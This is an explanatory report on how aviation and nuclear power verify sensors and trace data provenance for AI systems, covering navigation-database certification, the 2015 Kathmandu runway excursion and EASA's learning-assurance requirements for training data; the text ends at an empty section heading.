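# Data provenance and sensor verification for AI in aerospace and nuclear power

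## Inputs to AI, and how aviation and nuclear power decide how much proof they need

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and everything done to it since. Sensor verification means checking that a sensor's reading matches the physical quantity it measures closely enough for the intended use. Any artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on both, because even a model with no programming errors can give wrong answers if it learned from bad data or receives a bad reading.

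Aviation and nuclear power had established ways of checking data and sensors long before they used machine learning. Suppliers of airline navigation databases document each processing step, and reactor operators measure the same quantity with several instruments, compare the readings and recalibrate the instruments on a schedule. Engineers in both industries are now extending these practices to machine-learning models. How much evidence they must produce depends on what would happen if the function failed, so they grade those consequences before deciding how to check data or sensors.

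### Three kinds of input

Developers use training data to set the model's internal numbers, called weights, and test data to measure how well it performs. Stored reference data, such as the runway positions and flight procedures in a navigation database, stay fixed for a period while the system looks up values in them. Live sensor readings arrive continuously and describe the current state of the aircraft or plant.

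An error does different damage in each kind of input. A mislabelled image in a training set affects the model's weights, and correcting the label afterwards does not fix a model already trained. A wrong runway coordinate reaches every aircraft that loads that edition of the database, but a new edition removes it. Suppliers can also check the coordinate before release against written data quality requirements, such as those for accuracy and resolution. A false reading from one transmitter affects one plant, perhaps for a minute, and the crew may have only seconds to notice.

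The categories overlap because a plant's stored readings often become training data for later models. An instrument fault can therefore affect a model through both its training data and its live inputs.

### The path of one reading

A transmitter that measures coolant pressure in a reactor might have a range of 0 to 20 megapascals (MPa) and be measuring a true pressure of 15.5 MPa. A thin water-filled pipe, called the sensing line, carries the pressure to a diaphragm inside the transmitter. If the pipe is partly blocked, the reading is still correct when pressure is steady but lags when pressure changes quickly. The diaphragm bends under the pressure, and electronics convert the bending into an electric current. Age and heat can cause a slow shift in this conversion, called drift.

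The current usually runs from 4 milliamps at the bottom of the range to 20 at the top, so 15.5 MPa becomes 16.4 milliamps. Starting at 4 lets the receiver distinguish zero pressure from a cut wire, which gives no current. Moisture in a connector is harder to detect because it can change the current slightly and still leave a plausible value.

At the far end, a resistor turns the current into a voltage, which a converter samples and turns into an integer. A 12-bit converter with a 5-volt range resolves steps of about 0.006 MPa here, which is ample. Sampling too slowly does more harm. At one sample per second, with no filter before the converter, a pressure oscillation of 0.9 cycles per second appears as one with a ten-second period. Software then scales the integer back into pressure. If someone has configured the software for a 0 to 25 MPa transmitter, the display shows 19.4 MPa even though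 every component in the chain is working as built.

The reading next crosses a network and enters a database with a time stamp. If the clocks used for time stamps differ by a few seconds, an effect can appear to come before its cause. To save space, many of these databases record a new value only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.1 MPa, the small fluctuations of a healthy sensor go unrecorded and the archive shows a flat line.

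Preprocessing, the last step before the model, fills gaps, resamples the series and rescales the values. Filling gaps with the last good value makes a dead transmitter look like a working one with a very steady reading. Rescaling usually subtracts an average. If the software recalculates that average from recent live data, it also subtracts sensor drift, which hides the drift from the model.

Most of these faults produce a plausible number, so a simple range check would miss them. Preprocessing in service also has to match preprocessing in training. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) describes preprocessing meant to keep an aircraft camera's images consistent in type with the model's training images.

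### Verification and validation

Validation establishes that a requirement is complete and correct, and verification establishes that the system meets it. Suppose a pressure reading must be accurate to within 0.1 MPa. Engineers validate this requirement by checking whether 0.1 MPa is tight enough to shut the reactor down in time, and they verify that the installed transmitter meets it by comparing the transmitter with a reference. A transmitter that passes this comparison can still be unsafe if nobody validated the 0.1 MPa limit.

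Machine-learning developers also use the word "validation" differently. Their "validation set" is data held back during training to compare versions of a model, and the two meanings conflict in aviation documents. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the draft industry standard uses the terms. Validation covers the requirements and architecture of the learned component, while verification covers its outputs, namely the datasets, the descriptions of data processing and the trained model. Engineers would therefore verify a dataset against requirements, as they would a part.

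### Aviation: from consequence to assurance level

In the United States, deciding how much proof a large aeroplane needs starts with a list of failure conditions, each graded by its worst credible effect. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on system safety, defines five classes of failure condition and sets a tolerable average probability for four of them. Industry guidelines for systems (ARP4754) and software (DO-178C) add assurance levels, from A for the most rigorous development to E for the least.

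| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
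| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None set | E |

One failure in 10⁹ flight hours is one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. The FAA traces this figure to Concorde, and it rests on rough estimates. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so they assumed that an aeroplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred to get 10⁻⁹ for each.

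The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and several failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The FAA therefore gives little credit for redundancy to three airspeed sensors that ice can block at the same time. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable.

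The FAA treats hidden failures separately. This matters for sensors because a backup may fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aeroplane one fault away from disaster. One way to satisfy the FAA is to keep the backup's failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours. In a simple two-failure case, the remaining sensor must fail no more than about once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ gives the required 10⁻⁹.

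These probabilities apply to hardware. Software does not wear out; its faults are design errors that are present from the start and cause failures only when particular inputs trigger them. Aviation's software guidelines therefore deliberately avoid failure probabilities, as Pai explains, and require more rigorous development when a failure would have more serious consequences. The FAA accepts this approach for complex systems because nobody can test all their states.

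### Nuclear power: classes, layers and the assumed failure

Nuclear regulators also grade systems by the consequences of failure, but they rely less on a numerical target. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases classification mainly on deterministic analysis, supplemented by probabilities. In deterministic analysis, engineers assume a failure occurs and show that the plant survives it. Classification is tied to three main safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material.

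In the IAEA's scheme, designers ask what would happen if a function did not respond when needed. Severity is high if the result could exceed the limits for the accidents the plant is built to withstand, medium if it could exceed those for expected disturbances such as a turbine trip, and low if workers could receive doses above authorised limits. Designers also consider how often the plant will need the function and whether it brings the plant under control at once or keeps it safe later. They then assign the function to one of three safety categories. Emergency shutdown of the reactor is in category 1 because its failure could have high-severity consequences. Monitoring that informs staff and emergency services during an accident belongs at least in category 3.

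The most important function that a piece of equipment serves determines its class. If the pressure transmitter described earlier feeds the shutdown system, it belongs to the top class even if it also feeds an office display. Where equipment of different classes connects, the IAEA calls for an isolating device, such as an optical isolator, that meets the higher class. A diagnostic model could then read a copy of the shutdown signal without being able to disturb the original.

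Classification works alongside defence in depth, which uses successive layers of protection so that each covers for failures in the one before. The usual five layers are preventing abnormal operation, detecting and correcting it, controlling accidents, limiting severe accidents and responding off site. All five rely on sensors, and one false reading could cause errors in several layers if they share an instrument.

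Under the single-failure criterion in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, no single failure may disable the protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and starts the shutdown. Taking a channel out of service must not remove the minimum redundancy either, unless the operator can demonstrate acceptable reliability another way. This is one reason plants install four voting channels, since two still remain if one fails while staff are testing another. The NRC also requires the system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state when it loses power, and limits how much equipment it may share with ordinary plant control.

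Multiple failures from one occurrence count as a single failure here too, but the criteria still list "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that need further definition. Four redundant copies of the same program or trained model can fail this way, because they will all make the same mistake when given the same misleading input.

### Why assurance built on code does not fit a learned model

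In conventional software assurance, engineers write down what the software must do, break that into detailed requirements and write code for each, so that a reviewer can trace any line of code back to a requirement. They also base tests on the requirements and measure which code the tests run, which is called structural coverage. If no test runs a piece of code, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code, and engineers find unintended functions by checking which is the case.

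This method does not work for a neural network, even when the code is flawless. The program that runs the network may be a few loops of multiplication and addition, which are easy to trace and to cover completely. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which no engineer wrote and reviewers cannot match individually to requirements. Coverage also becomes meaningless. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning and set out what a new standard would need.

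The data largely replaces the detailed requirement. Nobody can specify in pixels what a "No Entry" sign looks like from every angle and in every light, so the developers supply examples. Any gap in the examples is a gap in the specification, which is why European regulators ask for learning assurance, meaning planned evidence that the data, training and testing were sound.

Failure probability changes its meaning too. A model whose weights stay fixed always gives the same response to an identical input, right or wrong. Randomness comes from the inputs, and Pai accordingly defines the probability of failure as

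P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, 1(x) equals 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is how often x occurs in use. Suppose a model fails on every foggy image and on no others. Where 1 percent of images are foggy, its failure probability is 1 percent; at a foggier airport it might be 10 percent, with the same weights and the same code. A dirty lens or a drifting transmitter has a similar effect, because it changes which inputs reach the model.

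Pai applies the idea to a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a prohibited area. A missed warning is a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, and Pai halves that because an average flight passes two signs. The system confirms a sign from a sequence of 12 images, so the model doesn't have to be right about every image. But the first assumption in the derivation is that the camera works normally, is calibrated and captures the scene faithfully, so the model's performance target holds only while somebody verifies the sensor.

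### Advisory uses and safety functions

Regulators have responded by admitting machine learning at the low end of the scale. In aviation, the leading American example is a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace, in which a compact neural network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. The adviser is at level D, the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, and the FAA has agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will initially accept only applications whose learned components are below levels A and B and are trained on labelled examples before use. Neither authority lets applicants claim a lower level for a network merely because it is one part of a larger system.

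Nuclear plants use AI mostly to help staff with diagnosis, planning and paperwork, not for safety actions such as tripping a reactor. According to the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, most proposed applications were still in pilot phases. Several plants already used algorithms to sort reports of equipment problems by severity, and operators of boiling water reactors had a model that predicts how much moisture the steam will carry into the turbine. Tools that flag possible flaws in ultrasonic inspection data had reached field trials. Large language models help staff search and summarise documents, though the IAEA warns that relying on pretrained models makes it harder to see what data they were trained on.

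Advice is harder to separate from safety when a model monitors sensors. The IAEA lists avoiding unnecessary calibration as a benefit of such monitoring. If a model wrongly classifies a drifting transmitter in the protection system as not needing recalibration, and staff follow that advice, the reactor runs with a drifting safety instrument even though the model never sent a signal to the protection system.

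## How aviation certifies the databases aircraft navigate by

An airliner's flight management system navigates using a database of runways, waypoints, radio beacons and flight procedures. On many approaches the autopilot steers towards coordinates from this database, so a wrong coordinate can take the aircraft to the wrong place even when every instrument works correctly. The main safeguard is a standard for processing aeronautical data, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2015 as DO-200B. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent as ED-76A and updated it in 2024 as *ED-76B*.

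Aircraft have used navigation databases since the 1970s, but according to the FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016), the agency had no means of overseeing them before 2005. Coyle (1997), writing for Transport Canada, had already proposed a notice to warn the industry about errors in the databases.

### The chain from state to cockpit

The data chain starts with a state, which publishes official information about its airports and airspace. A data provider collects these publications from many states and converts them into a common format. An avionics manufacturer adapts the data to its equipment, and an airline loads it into its aircraft. At each handover, the two parties agree on data quality requirements. Standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation body, cover the quality of the data the state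 originates, which is outside the scope of DO-200B.

The data change format several times on the way to the aircraft. Bjelkarøy's *From Signal Inspection to Data Validation* describes states storing their data in a format that links related objects, so that closing a runway also flags every approach to it. The provider converts this into ARINC 424, a rigid text format from the 1970s designed for computers with little memory, and extracts the regions and procedures that a customer needs. The avionics manufacturer then removes or flags any flight path its equipment cannot fly and packs the rest into its own binary format. Each conversion is meant to preserve the meaning of the data but could change it by mistake, and the whole cycle repeats every 28 days.

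### Seven properties of a data item

The FAA describes data quality by seven characteristics, a list that European regulators later reused for machine-learning training data. The table applies them to a runway threshold, where the part of the runway available for landing begins. The table's accuracy, resolution and integrity values come from EUROCONTROL (2014), the European air traffic organisation, which took them from ICAO.

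| Characteristic | Meaning | For a runway threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close the value is to the truth | Within 1 m |
| Resolution | The smallest step in which the value is written | 1/100 of an arc second, about 30 cm |
| Assurance level | How sure users must be that the value has not been lost or altered | Critical, the highest grade |
| Timeliness | Whether the value is valid for its period of use | Available before it takes effect and kept until it expires |
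| Completeness | Whether everything the user needs is there | Every threshold the airline may land on |
| Traceability | Whether an auditor can follow the value back to its origin | A record of each change since the survey |
| Format | How the value is arranged | The fixed columns of ARINC 424 |

Recording a coordinate at a finer resolution does not make the survey more accurate, but too coarse a resolution adds rounding error. An arc second of latitude is about 31 m, so a coordinate written in whole seconds cannot reliably meet a 1 m accuracy requirement.

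The assurance level depends on how likely corrupted data would be to put the aircraft at severe risk. EUROCONTROL (2018) gives the three ICAO grades: critical data, for which that probability is high; essential data, for which it is low; and routine data, for which it is very low. A runway threshold is critical, and a radio beacon at an airport is essential. The boundary of a large region of airspace is routine, and its published position need only be accurate to 2 km.

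These grades determine how rigorously suppliers process the data, from data process assurance level 1 for critical data to level 3 for routine data. If a supplier mixes grades in one dataset, the FAA recommends processing all of it at the higher level; otherwise the supplier must keep the grades separate. Data that meet none of the three levels must carry a distinguishable "Level 4" marking, and the airline must decide whether the data are good enough.

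ICAO originally defined data integrity numerically, but EUROCONTROL argues that the acceptable error rates for critical and essential data are so small that a qualitative method is necessary. EUROCONTROL therefore adopts the approach that aviation already uses for software.

### Approving the process

The FAA evaluates a database supplier's data quality requirements and its process for meeting them, rather than checking the contents of each new database. Once it has accepted both, the supplier can issue new editions without going through a design change each time. A new edition comes out every 28 days, so checking each one before installation would mean 13 approvals a year for each product, each covering a vast number of values. The FAA still allows a database to be approved as part of an aircraft installation, but doesn't expect this to work for large databases or for any that change more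 than once a year. Volume is an even greater obstacle to checking the web-scale data behind general-purpose AI.

Acceptance takes the form of a letter. A Type 1 letter confirms that a supplier's process meets the requirements agreed with its customer, usually an avionics manufacturer. It does not establish that the data suit particular equipment, so the holder cannot use it to supply data directly to airlines for loading. A Type 2 letter also covers compatibility with equipment listed by model and part number. The applicant must show, for example through system tests or sampling, that the data quality requirements suit that equipment's function.

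The agency audits the supplier's premises before issuing a letter. Under the FAA's *How to Evaluate and Accept Processes for Aeronautical Database Suppliers* (2016), a typical team has two to five people, including one who knows the avionics and another who can assess data-processing software. The team concentrates on the steps most likely to produce erroneous data and checks how the supplier handles questionable values it cannot resolve. The supplier must correct any outright non-compliance before it gets the letter, and the agency can revoke the letter later if problems remain.

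Suppliers that hold the letter must also audit themselves at least once a year and report confirmed safety-related errors to customers and the FAA within 72 hours of discovering them. They must send a release statement with every database, listing the letter's current status, any departures from the agreed requirements and any alterations to the data. The airline must review this statement before loading the database, and should learn from it if the supplier has left out an approach because the source looked wrong. The airline retains final responsibility for whether the data are fit for use.

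### Validating data, verifying data and qualifying tools

Validation means checking that a data item's value is correct for the thing it describes, while verification means checking that a processing step has preserved that value. If a state publishes a runway threshold's position with a 100 m error and the data provider copies it exactly, the provider's output passes verification. Only validation, such as a check against an independent survey, would reveal the error.

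The FAA requires suppliers to validate data from unofficial sources. They need not validate data that a state has officially published, or data from a supplier that already holds a letter, although the agency recommends checking whenever possible. This avoids repeating the same work at every link, but it also means that a state's mistake can pass through the whole chain without anyone being required to look for it. Bjelkarøy describes an inexpensive remedy. The organisations that test new flight procedures keep their own precisely surveyed runway positions, and their software can automatically compare these with incoming ARINC 424 data and flag differences.

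Software does much of the processing, so suppliers must also show that it does not introduce errors or miss the ones it should detect. This is called tool qualification. The evidence required depends on the grade of the data and on whether anything else would catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose a program converts threshold coordinates from text to binary. If nothing checks the output, EUROCONTROL classes this as sole reliance on the tool, and the supplier must qualify the tool to the full standard for critical data. If a second program turns the binary back into text and compares it with the original, the supplier can justify providing less evidence for the first. The second program must not share the first one's conversion routine.

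### One coordinate from survey to cockpit

In early 2015, the published position of the runway 02 threshold at Kathmandu, Nepal, was 27°41′02.007″N, 085°21′12.215″E. A surveyor measures such a position on the ground, and the state publishes it. The data provider then rounds it to hundredths of an arc second to fit the ARINC 424 format, where the latitude becomes N27410201. The rounding moves the point by less than 20 cm, well within the 1 m requirement. The avionics manufacturer packs the position into binary, and the airline loads it into the aircraft.

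A checksum can protect the file at each transfer. The usual kind, a cyclic redundancy check, treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by an agreed divisor using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder. The sender supplies the remainder with the file. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the file if the remainder differs.

The characters "2" and "6" differ by a single bit in ordinary text encoding, so one flipped bit could turn N27410201 into N27410601. This would move the threshold 123 m north, and the new number would still look plausible. A standard 32-bit check catches every single-bit error. The check has 2³² possible values, so a file with heavier, random corruption passes by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases.

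The checksum no longer applies once the manufacturer converts the file from text to binary, because the conversion may change every bit. The manufacturer then calculates a new checksum, but this can't detect any errors the conversion program has already introduced, so tool qualification and verification have to guard against them. An ordinary checksum also doesn't stop deliberate tampering, since anyone who alters the file can calculate a matching checksum. The FAA therefore also requires suppliers to confirm that data come from known sources and to prevent unauthorised access to data and tools.

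A value that was wrong at the survey passes all of these checks. If the surveyor had written 06.007 seconds instead of 02.007, the state would have published the wrong figure, the provider would have encoded it correctly and each checksum would have matched. Integrity, in the ICAO wording quoted in EUROCONTROL's *Definitions*, means assurance that a value "has not been lost or altered since the origination or authorized amendment", so a coordinate that was wrong when it was surveyed can still have perfect integrity.

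Both kinds of error turn up in routine work. In February 2026, the data provider NAVBLUE (2026) withheld the most precise version of a satellite-guided approach at a Canadian airport because the state's data did not match the published checksum. In March, NAVBLUE's *Omitted Notification Bulletin* (2026) listed a Swedish procedure with a holding course of 351°, which the state confirmed should have been 171°, the opposite direction. A checksum would not have caught that error. In June, NAVBLUE withheld data for two approaches in the Netherlands because the state had renamed the runways but left the old names in the data used for satellite guidance. The provider could catch this by comparing two parts of the same publication, without any other information about the runways.

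When a provider withholds the data, the customer has a missing value instead of a wrong one. EUROCAE's *Considerations for Aeronautical Data Alteration* (2022) does not count withholding as alteration, so the provider does not have to guess what the state meant.

### The wrong threshold at Kathmandu

On 4 March 2015, a Turkish Airlines Airbus A330 carrying 235 people landed in fog at Kathmandu with its left main wheels on the grass. The nose gear collapsed and the aircraft slid to a stop beside the runway. One passenger was slightly injured during the evacuation. *Investigation of Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines TC-JOC, A330-303, at TIA* (2015), by Nepal's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, found that the aircraft's navigation database contained the position of a runway threshold that had never existed.

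Nepal's aviation authority had planned to move the runway threshold 120 m north during construction work. On 1 January it published the new coordinates in whole seconds (27°41′06″N, 085°21′13″E), effective from 5 February. That point was about 26 m left of the centreline of a runway 46 m wide, so the published threshold lay just off the pavement.

The commission pointed to the low resolution of the coordinates, but this probably does not account for the whole error, because correct rounding to whole arcseconds at Kathmandu moves a point by at most about 21 m. A comparison with the old threshold would have exposed the problem, since the line from the old position to the new one points about 10 degrees east of north, while a runway numbered 02 points roughly 20 degrees east of north.

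The authority reissued the notice on 29 January to correct other errors, without changing the coordinates. On 4 February it cancelled the move, but the cut-off for the next database edition had already passed, so database providers included the planned threshold. They then failed to remove it from the following edition. On 2 March another Turkish Airlines crew reported that their navigation display had shown no deviation at the minimum height for the approach, although the aircraft was too high and left of the runway. The airline did not process the report in time to act on it.

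Two days later the A330's crew kept the autopilot engaged until 14 feet above the ground. The main wheels touched down 21.6 m and 32.1 m left of the centreline, so the middle of the aircraft was off by about 27 m, almost exactly the error in the database.

Even so, Nepal's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to continue below the minimum height without seeing the runway. Pilots are supposed to fly the last part of this approach by eye, and a crew that could see the runway would have lined up with it whatever the database contained. The commission did not list the coordinates even as a contributing factor. A later ICAO presentation, *Lessons Learned Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines TC-JOC*, does list them, and the touchdown position supports including them. The crew's decision removed the last check on the database, which then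 determined where the aircraft came down.

The state erred first, by publishing an inaccurate position for a change and then cancelling the change too late. The providers missed the cancellation, and the airline missed the warning from its own crew. The commission recommended changes at all three. But under the FAA's guidance of the following year, a provider that received the same coordinates in an official state publication would still not have to validate them.

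Database approval cannot prevent errors in data that crews enter by hand. Six days after the Kathmandu accident, the crew of an AirAsia X A330 near Sydney typed in the aircraft's starting position, using a method the manufacturer did not recommend. Citing the Australian investigation, AeroInside's *Air Asia X A333 near Sydney on Mar 10th 2015* reports that they entered a longitude of 15°19.8′ east instead of 151°9.8′. The navigation systems started with an error of more than 11,000 km, and the flight diverted to Melbourne.

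## Aviation's rules for the data that trains a model

The navigation-database standard, DO-200B (ED-76A in Europe), does not apply directly to machine learning, as *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) noted. A supplier can also comply with it without showing anything about the data themselves. Training data need more than the standard requires. A runway threshold has one correct position, which a surveyor can measure again, but a million runway images can all be sharp and correctly labelled and still be unfit for training because none shows snow.

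The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this problem through learning assurance. In March 2024 EASA set out the details in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that can act under a person's oversight (Level 2). Its requirements are numbered objectives, most with "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence EASA expects to accept. Issue 02 is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, and in June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which covers more kinds of AI.

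### The operational design domain

Before collecting data, engineers describe the operational domain of the whole system, meaning the conditions it has to work in, and refine it into the operational design domain (ODD) of the component that contains the model. Under Objective DA-03, they define the ODD's parameters and trace each one to its counterpart in the system's operational domain, if it has one. Some parameters, such as a camera's contrast or the blur caused by vibration, have no counterpart because they describe the sensor.

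A parameter's range in the ODD can be narrower than in the system's domain. An aircraft might fly in heavy rain while its model is designed only for light rain. Occasionally the range is wider, because training on conditions beyond the limit can improve the model's performance. Ranges can also depend on one another. Specialists in both the aircraft system and the model then review the parameters, including those that engineers can describe only in words, such as the weather in a camera image.

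Research at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on VerticalCAS shows what this involves. VerticalCAS is a set of experimental neural networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines its ODD by five inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two are closest, and the previous advice. It limits the relative altitude to 1,500 feet above or below and the time to between 0 and 60 seconds. A later paper on the same system, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), uses limits of 2,800 feet and 40 seconds.

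Both papers present these numbers as illustrations of a method, but every later check on the data depends on where the ODD's boundaries are set. An encounter with 2,000 feet of separation lies outside the first ODD and inside the second, so the same data set could be complete for one and have many gaps for the other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) defines another ODD for this use, in more detail than the earlier ones.

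The newer EASA documents keep the ODD and give it more weight. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the NPA, EASA says that organisations will have to define an operational domain for each AI system and show that their data represent it. Proposed Issue 03 describes the domains as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters. Engineers show that the input fell within boundaries they had declared and tested, instead of tracing a network's output to a written requirement. Monitors can check the same boundaries in flight.

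### Writing requirements for the data

Under objective DA-04, the applicant writes data quality requirements for all training, validation and test data. EASA starts from the seven characteristics that ED-76A applies to navigation data, and several carry over almost unchanged. A measured altitude still needs a stated accuracy and resolution, and protection against corruption in storage or transfer.

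A supplier can check that a navigation database is complete by comparing it with a list of what the airline needs. No such list exists for a training set, which is complete if its examples cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). EASA also sets requirements for training data that navigation databases do not have to meet. Labels must meet a stated quality, the data must represent the conditions of use, and the training and test sets must be sufficiently independent. The applicant must also specify any deliberate changes to the data, such as removing names.

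When data come from outside the company, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage in the data's history as the origin, provided that the applicant explains how the source was managed up to that point. A developer who downloads a public image collection could start the detailed record at the download. This makes public data usable, but errors introduced before the download become harder to trace.

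The requirements become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. EASA may accept some overlap between the training and test data for a low-criticality use, but it expects strict independence for a more critical one. It handles deliberate data poisoning separately, under its security objectives.

### Collecting, labelling and preparing

Objective DM-01 requires the applicant to identify sources and collect data that match the ODD. Where real data leave gaps, the applicant may alter existing examples, such as by rotating or cropping images, or add synthetic ones from a simulator. Rotating a picture of a dry runway gives the model another viewing angle but no examples of snow. A simulator can add snow, but only as realistically as its programmers have modelled it.

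People or software then label the data according to written instructions that the applicant has reviewed (DM-02). If another company does the labelling, the applicant must set the quality requirements for it. EASA asks for special attention to labels because the model learns them as the truth. Random mistakes tend to lower the test score, which makes them easier to notice. A consistent mistake may go unnoticed, because if every labeller misreads a sign in the same way, the model learns the misreading and its wrong answers match the wrong labels in the test set.

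Under objectives DM-03 to DM-05, the applicant documents each step of data preparation. These steps include converting units, filling gaps, handling extreme values and calculating new quantities, such as speed from successive positions. After every transformation, the data must still meet the quality requirements.

One of EASA's examples shows why that last condition matters. For missing values, such as a lost radar plot in the middle of an aircraft's track, EASA suggests deleting the row or filling the gap, generally with the average of the data set. Suppose an aircraft is at 10,000 feet before the gap and 9,800 feet after it, while the average altitude in the data set is 25,000 feet. Filling the gap with the average would create a false jump of 15,000 feet. A check against the accuracy requirement would catch this error, and interpolating between the neighbouring points would avoid it.

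Rescaling can do damage too. A common method, min–max normalisation, maps each value x to a number between 0 and 1:

x′ = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If relative altitudes range from −1,500 to 1,500 feet, normalisation turns a difference of 100 feet into 0.033. A single corrupted record of 28,500 feet would widen the range to 30,000 feet, shrinking the same difference to 0.0033 and placing every genuine altitude in the lowest tenth of the scale. Engineers may therefore deal with extreme values before normalising the data.

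### Separating the test set and tracing every item

The applicant divides the data into training, validation and test sets (DM-06). Developers keep the test set for verifying the trained model, then use it again after converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.

For safety-related uses, no data point in the test set may appear in the training or validation set. EASA prefers real data for testing, with synthetic data for conditions such as flight at or beyond the aircraft's limits. It makes an exception for surrogate models, such as Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser. These models imitate a slower, more exact calculation, which can generate as many correct answers as the developer needs.

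Training and test sets that share no points may still be only weakly independent when the data are sequential. The DLR data come from simulated encounters that begin about 55 seconds before the aircraft are closest. Consecutive rows from one encounter are almost identical, so a random split by row would put near-copies of the training data into the test set without repeating any point. Splitting by whole encounter, or by flight for recorded data, prevents this. In their later paper, Stefani and colleagues assume that the sets are independent but do not test this assumption.

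The test set can also lose its value through use. If a model fails the test and the developers change the data or training in response, they have learned something from the test set, and EASA warns that they may then need a new test set. A project that expects several rounds of correction should therefore collect more test data than one test needs.

Objective DM-07 covers verification of the data throughout the process, including traceability. The applicant must be able to trace each data set through every intermediate version back to its source, and must show that each operation is reproducible. In practice this means keeping the original recordings, the exact version and settings of each program, and the starting value of any random selection, so that someone else can rerun the process and compare the results. If investigators later find that one camera had a faulty lens, they can use the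 same records to identify every training image it took.

The NPA broadly keeps these requirements. EASA's description in Halldale lists traceability, independence between data sets, quality controls, labelling where necessary and continuing verification. It also strongly emphasises bias and fairness, particularly where the data are personal. Like Issue 02, the NPA rules out models that keep learning in service. Developers must retrain offline and release each update through a controlled process, so the approved data sets always correspond to the model in use.

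### Checking completeness

EASA suggests checking whether data cover the ODD by dividing each parameter's range into bins. The bins divide the domain into cells, and engineers count the data points in each cell. With k bins for each of p parameters, there are kᵖ cells. Six parameters with five bins each give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and ten give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. If each cell needs 100 examples, six parameters require about 1.6 million examples and ten require nearly a billion. Images are even harder to cover, because nobody can list every possible background as a set of parameters.

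Stefani and colleagues ran this check on VerticalCAS, using 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations. They divided altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and time into 60, and kept the nine possible values of the previous advice. This gave 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

They reduced this number in two stages. The intruder always flew level in the simulations, so they replaced its 32 vertical speeds with one, and they also merged the nine values of the previous advice. That left 192,000 cells. They then removed cells that they judged unable to lead to a collision, starting with those where the aircraft were too far apart vertically to meet in time. Their aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and they count a vertical gap of 100 feet as a conflict. At τ seconds before closest approach, the largest relevant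 gap in feet is therefore

h(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ).

The limit is 633 feet ten seconds before closest approach, and the whole altitude range is relevant about 26 seconds or more before it. Also removing encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically left 76,416 cells.

The data covered only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62 percent. Before the second stage, the data had covered 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.36 percent, so the researchers discarded more than two-thirds of the occupied cells as irrelevant. The original simulations were not designed to cover the ODD, so the low figure is not evidence against VerticalCAS. It does show that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage, since nearly two million rows fell into a few thousand cells. The program also lists the empty cells, which engineers can use to set up new simulations.

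The reduction needs scrutiny because the networks still receive the previous advice as an input, so a cell counts as covered even if the simulations tried it with only one of the nine values. Aircraft that are moving apart can also reverse direction, and the networks must still give safe advice when they do. Restoring the intruder's 32 vertical speeds would multiply the number of cells again. A covered cell also shows only that someone tried the system there, not that it gave the right advice.

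### Checking representativeness

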